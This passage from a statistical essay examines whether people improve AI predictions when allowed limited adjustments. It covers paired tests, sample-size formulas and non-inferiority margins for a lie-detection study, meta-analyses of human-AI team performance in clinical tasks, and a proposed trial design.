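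Suppose a reader raises the Stansted statement from 0.42 to 0.50 and leaves statement 7, an honest one, at 0.45. The squared gaps between these probabilities and the outcomes add up to 0.45. Swapping the shifts would leave the Stansted statement at 0.42 and raise statement 7 to 0.53, for a worse total of 0.62. Hundreds of such pairs can show whether the reader does better than guessing, but one pair can't, because a guess would assign the shifts correctly half the time.

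The paired cases need to have nearly the same model probability. Someone who takes ten points off every probability above 0.70 will improve an overconfident model and beat a shuffle across all cases. That person gains nothing over a matched shuffle, which is the correct result because recalibration could make the same correction without anyone reading the cases.

People can do worse than the model alone and still pass this test. *Auditing for Human Expertise* applied it to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard risk score was arguably more accurate than the doctors, yet their decisions contained information missing from the score's inputs. An agency that gets both results should look for a better way to use its staff's judgments, such as keeping only a fraction of each adjustment, before it stops using them.

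Random shifts are the weakest of the four baselines. If a coin toss had moved each of the detector's probabilities ten points up or down, it would have flipped half of the 180 reachable labels on average, with 56 harmful flips and 34 helpful ones, and accuracy would have dropped by about seven points. The limited judges lost less than two points, so they did much better than random shifts but did not improve on the detector. The comparison is more useful before a trial, when an agency can calculate how much harm random shifts would do under each limit it is considering.

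### A paired test of the lie-detection results

Because the judges and the detector labeled the same statements, the cleanest test ignores every statement on which the final label matched the detector's. Only the flips matter. If u is the number of helpful flips, v the number of harmful ones and n the number of cases, the change in accuracy is

(u − v)/n

and its standard error is

√(u + v − (u − v)²/n) / n

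The table applies this to the counts in Kleinberg and Verschuere's preprint.

| | Limit of ten points | Full override |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, final label right | 193 | 101 |
| Model right, final label wrong (harmful flip) | 28 | 114 |
| Model wrong, final label right (helpful flip) | 23 | 51 |
| Model wrong, final label wrong | 77 | 44 |
| Total | 321 | 310 |
| Change in accuracy | −1.6 points | −20.3 points |
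| 95% interval | −5.9 to +2.8 | −28.1 to −12.5 |

If human changes did neither good nor harm on average, each flip would be equally likely to help or harm. A split at least as uneven as 23 to 28 would then occur more than half the time, and one at least as uneven as 51 to 114 would occur less than once in 100,000 tries. This is called McNemar's test. Treating the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of statements would have widened the interval for the limit to about seven points either side, and offsetting that would have required nearly three times as many statements.

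Some of the preprint's figures are inconsistent. It gives 7.17% beside the 28 harmful flips and 8.72% beside the 23 helpful ones, but 28 of 321 is 8.72% and 23 is 7.17%. The percentages were probably swapped, because the counts reproduce the headline accuracies of 67% and 69%, and swapping the counts instead would make the limited judges more accurate than the detector. In the full-override group, the counts give an accuracy of 49%, as do the published true positive and true negative rates, approximately, but the results table gives 51%. The totals are also short of 325, by four statements in the limited group and 15 in the full-override group, although the preprint mentions only three exclusions. These discrepancies don't change the conclusion about full override. The result for the limit rests on a difference of only five statements, so it is worth checking the counts against the journal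 version's table or recomputing them from the open data before relying on them.

### How many cases it takes

An interval from −5.9 to +2.8 is compatible with a worthwhile improvement and with a loss that most agencies would refuse. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs roughly

n = 7.85 × f / d²

cases, where f is the share of labels that people flip. (The 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the normal-curve values for those two percentages.) In the limited group f was 51/321, or 0.159. Detecting a difference of two percentage points therefore takes about 3,100 cases, nearly ten times as many as Kleinberg and Verschuere had. Their experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six points.

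A narrower limit produces fewer flips and so needs fewer cases. If people flipped 8% of labels, about 1,600 would do.

Many agencies want people involved for legal reasons, or to get staff to accept the model. They don't need to show an improvement, only that any loss of accuracy is small. A non-inferiority test is designed to show this. The agency first states the largest loss it would tolerate, called the margin, and the design passes if the whole 95% interval for the change in accuracy lies above that loss. With a margin of three points, the lie-detection result fails, because the interval reaches down to −5.9. It would pass only with a margin of about six points, or 60 extra mistakes per 1,000 cases. "No significant difference" is much weaker evidence, because a small enough study will get that result whatever people do.

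The same formula gives the sample size if d is the distance between the true difference and the margin. With a margin of three points, about 1,400 cases are enough if the judges do not reduce accuracy. If they reduce it by one point, the distance shrinks to two points and the required sample is again 3,100 cases.

The agency has to choose the margin before it sees the results, because otherwise it could pick one that the design passes. A limit of zero passes every non-inferiority test, and so do judges who never move the slider, because in both cases the final probabilities are the model's own. Passing therefore shows only that people did little harm, and the agency needs the shuffled comparison to find out whether they did any good.

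### The cut at 52

About 49 fewer statements counted as deceptive under the limited judges' final ratings than under the detector's classifications. Part of that difference arose because the cutoff was 52 for the human ratings but 0.50 for the detector.

Lies make up 52% of the statements, so someone who calls every statement deceptive will be right 52% of the time. That makes 52% a sensible benchmark for accuracy, but it is no reason to set the threshold at 52.

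The cut-off alone explains only part of the change. The detector gave 27 statements a probability between 0.48 and 0.52. If half of them were above 0.50, the cut-off relabeled 13 or 14 without any human help, a little over a quarter of the 49 relabeled statements. Even if all 27 were above 0.50, it would account for just over half. The judges' average shift of 1.6 points towards "truthful", and the variation around that average, must explain the rest. Relabeling statements in this range barely affects accuracy, because the detector was right only half the time there, so about as many labels become correct as become wrong.

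This can be calculated rather than estimated, because the data are public on the Open Science Framework, a website where researchers share their materials. An analyst could label the statements three times: by the detector's probability with a cut-off of 0.50, by the same probability with a cut-off of 0.52, and by the judges' final probability with a cut-off of 0.52. The change from the first set of labels to the second is the effect of the cut-off, and the change from the second to the third is the effect of the judges. Future studies can avoid the problem by using the same cut-off throughout.

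### One judge or three

Kleinberg and Verschuere averaged about three judges per statement, so what they tested was a small panel. A border post would have one officer.

Averaging the judges' adjustments hides a lot of noise. If a statement's probability is five points from the threshold and judges move the slider ten points up or down at random, a single judge flips the label half the time. With three judges, the average crosses the threshold only if all three move towards it, a one-in-eight chance. So the limit may look safer in the published results than it would be with individual judges. Anyone can settle this too with the open data, by picking one judge per statement at random, calculating the accuracy, and repeating many times.

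Each judge also rated five statements, and those ratings are not independent, because a trusting person will tend to lower all of them. The paired test above treats them as independent, so its intervals are somewhat too narrow. Loconte and colleagues accounted for this in their main analysis by using a statistical model with a separate baseline for each participant and each statement.

If each case has one judge, each judge handles m cases, and the effects of the same judge's changes have a correlation of r, the study needs about 1 + (m − 1)r times as many cases as it would if every case had a different judge. With a correlation of 0.1 (an invented figure), the number of cases needed rises from 3,100 to about 4,300 with five cases per judge, and to about 18,000 with 50. Statistically, it is therefore best to have many judges with a few cases each.

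But people who see five cases and never get the answers cannot learn when to trust the model. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined 74 studies of people working with AI. The typical study had one session of 30 cases and did not tell people the outcomes. Only ten studies included groups that got feedback. Those groups did 0.12 standard deviations better than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, while groups without feedback did 0.17 worse. Both differences are compatible with zero, and no study randomly varied the feedback, so the results suggest that feedback helps but don't establish it.

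Feedback can teach people something about a model. In Li and Steyvers's *Learning to Trust* (2026), 200 participants guessed whether an AI was right, seeing only its stated confidence, and learned the answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 62% in the first ten trials to 86% in the last ten with a reasonably well-calibrated AI, and from 55% to 87% with an overconfident one. The task was easy to learn, though, because the confidence scores separated right from wrong answers well enough for an ideal observer to reach 97%. Participants mostly learned to recalibrate the AI's confidence, which a formula can do from past cases. A trial with a limit on adjustments should start from a recalibrated model, so that anything people learn adds to what the formula can do.

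### Counting costs and paying judges

Suppose an agency considers a false accusation twice as harmful as a missed liar. The following table counts one point for each missed liar and two for each honest person flagged. The last two rows again assume bell-shaped scores.

| | Liars missed | Honest people flagged | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, usual threshold | 41 | 62 | 165 |
| Limit of ten points | 68 | 41 | 150 |
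| Model, threshold raised to flag 41 honest people | 64 | 41 | 146 |
| Model, best threshold for these costs | 95 | 21 | 137 |

With these costs, the judges beat the model only because its threshold was wrong for the agency's purposes. When the threshold is set to suit the costs, the model alone does better than the judges. An agency should therefore decide on its costs and adjust the model to them before testing whether people improve on it.

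The judges' pay should reflect what the trial measures. A bonus based on the squared gap, unlike one for each correct label, gives people a reason to think about cases whose label they can't change. Suppose a model gives a statement 0.80 and a judge believes the right figure is 0.30. Moving to 0.70 cuts the squared gap the judge expects from 0.46 to 0.37. This bonus also discourages exaggeration, because people earn the most on average by giving the permitted probability closest to what they believe.

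In lie detection experiments, the people who write the statements also need a reason to lie well. *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* describes an experiment that gave them incentives to be convincing, which Kleinberg and Verschuere's did not.

### Simulating a limit

Researchers who have data from a study with full override can simulate a limit by cutting off each person's change at c. This takes little work and lets them plot accuracy against every limit from zero to one for the same people and cases. If the real system would limit individuals, researchers should cut off each person's change before averaging.

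The simulated changes will probably be too large, because people make smaller changes when they can see a limit. Kleinberg and Verschuere's data offer a rare chance to measure this error, because they include a full-override group and a limited group for the same statements. An analyst could cap the full-override group's changes at ten points and check how well the results predict the limited group's labels, flips and AUC. If the simulation predicts accuracy poorly, as well as the size of the changes, simulated limits in other fields deserve little trust.

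Simulation can also estimate only the effects of limits tighter than the one studied. Answers from a study with a ten-point limit can show roughly what a five-point limit would do, but not how far people who moved the full ten points would have gone with a twenty-point limit. At best, a simulation can narrow down which limits are worth testing on real judges.

### How human and AI teams usually do

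Research on people working with AI has gradually adopted a stricter standard, which is that the combination should outperform the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) made this the main measure in its analysis of 106 experiments. On decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.27 standard deviations. On tasks such as writing, it did better by 0.19, though this gain could be due to chance. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the analysis mostly covers advice and full override.

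The effect of adding people can depend heavily on how good they are at the task. In two tasks with the same interface, pool of participants and AI accuracy (73%), adding people lowered accuracy to 69% for detecting fake hotel reviews, where people alone did poorly, but raised it to 90% for identifying birds, where people alone were right 81% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgment.

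The October 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues reaches the same conclusion for generative AI. It contains 1,955 comparisons of people with and without AI, but fewer than one in eleven also measured the AI alone. The rest don't show whether the people were needed. Teams did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, which is a reason to prefer referral to any design in which both judge every case.

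In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) consider a team that always follows the person and the AI when they agree. They prove that the team can beat both only if, when they disagree, the AI is wrong more often than right in the cases where the team sides with the person, and right more often than wrong in the cases where it sides with the AI. The first condition is equivalent to the flip count from the paired test. They also collected seven clinical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's, and then made a final one. The flips in this table come from their counts and compare the final diagnosis with the AI's.

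| Task | AI alone | Clinicians alone | Together | Helpful flips | Harmful flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 80% | 76% | 77% | 203 | 249 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 70% | 59% | 66% | 72 | 102 |
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 83% | 73% | 78% | 414 | 702 |
| Inflamed lesions, endoscopy | 81% | 78% | 80% | 339 | 360 |
| Spinal X-rays | 78% | 79% | 88% | 55 | 25 |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 80% | 83% | 84% | 546 | 360 |
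| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy | 73% | 77% | 80% | 1,199 | 424 |

The team beat the AI in the three studies where clinicians were already at least as good, and lost to it in the other four. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But their own counts suggest that clinicians in the four losing studies corrected the AI too much. Those who were wrong at first kept their answer 66% of the time when the AI was right, while those who were right at first switched to the AI's wrong answer only 14% of the time. None of these studies limited how far clinicians could move from the AI's answer, and the clinicians started from their own answer instead of the AI's, so a limit might well have changed the result.

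The three successes are both studies that used a real AI and one of the five that used a simulated AI. Two studies are too few to draw a conclusion from, but they are a reason to run a trial with the model that staff will use.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) is another exception to the poor average result. People working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, and they improved even on questions the AI couldn't solve alone. But today's models are much stronger than GPT-4o and leave people less to add. Working through a problem with a chatbot also gives people far more ways to contribute than a slider does.

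### A trial that varies the limit

A study could answer most of the open questions about bounded adjustment with one set of cases and several groups of judges:

1. Recalibrate the model on past cases and set its threshold from the costs of each kind of error. Then leave both alone.
2. Choose new cases with known outcomes, in the mix that staff really see, and give judges the extra information that staff would have, such as a traveller's booking. Count the reachable cases at each limit before starting.
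3. Randomly assign judges to a visible limit of 5, 10 or 20 points or to full override, and have every group judge the same cases. The model alone needs no participants.
4. Tell all groups how accurate the model is, give feedback after each case, and pay a bonus based on squared error. Analyse the early and late cases separately.
5. Register the main test in advance. For example, each limit might have to come within two points of the model's accuracy, in an analysis that allows for repeated judgments by the same person.
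6. Plan for enough cases. Testing three limits calls for a stricter significance level, which raises the 3,100 cases to about 4,200 at the same flip rate, before any allowance for repeated judgments.
7. Pick the best limit using half of the cases and test it on the other half, since the winner among several limits will have had some luck.
8. For each limit, report helpful and harmful flips, both error rates, the AUC, the Brier score and the share of judgments at the edge of the range. Give the results for single judges as well as averages, and compare them with a moved threshold and with shuffled shifts.
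9. Publish every individual shift along with the model's probability and the outcome, so that others can test narrower limits or different costs without recruiting anyone.
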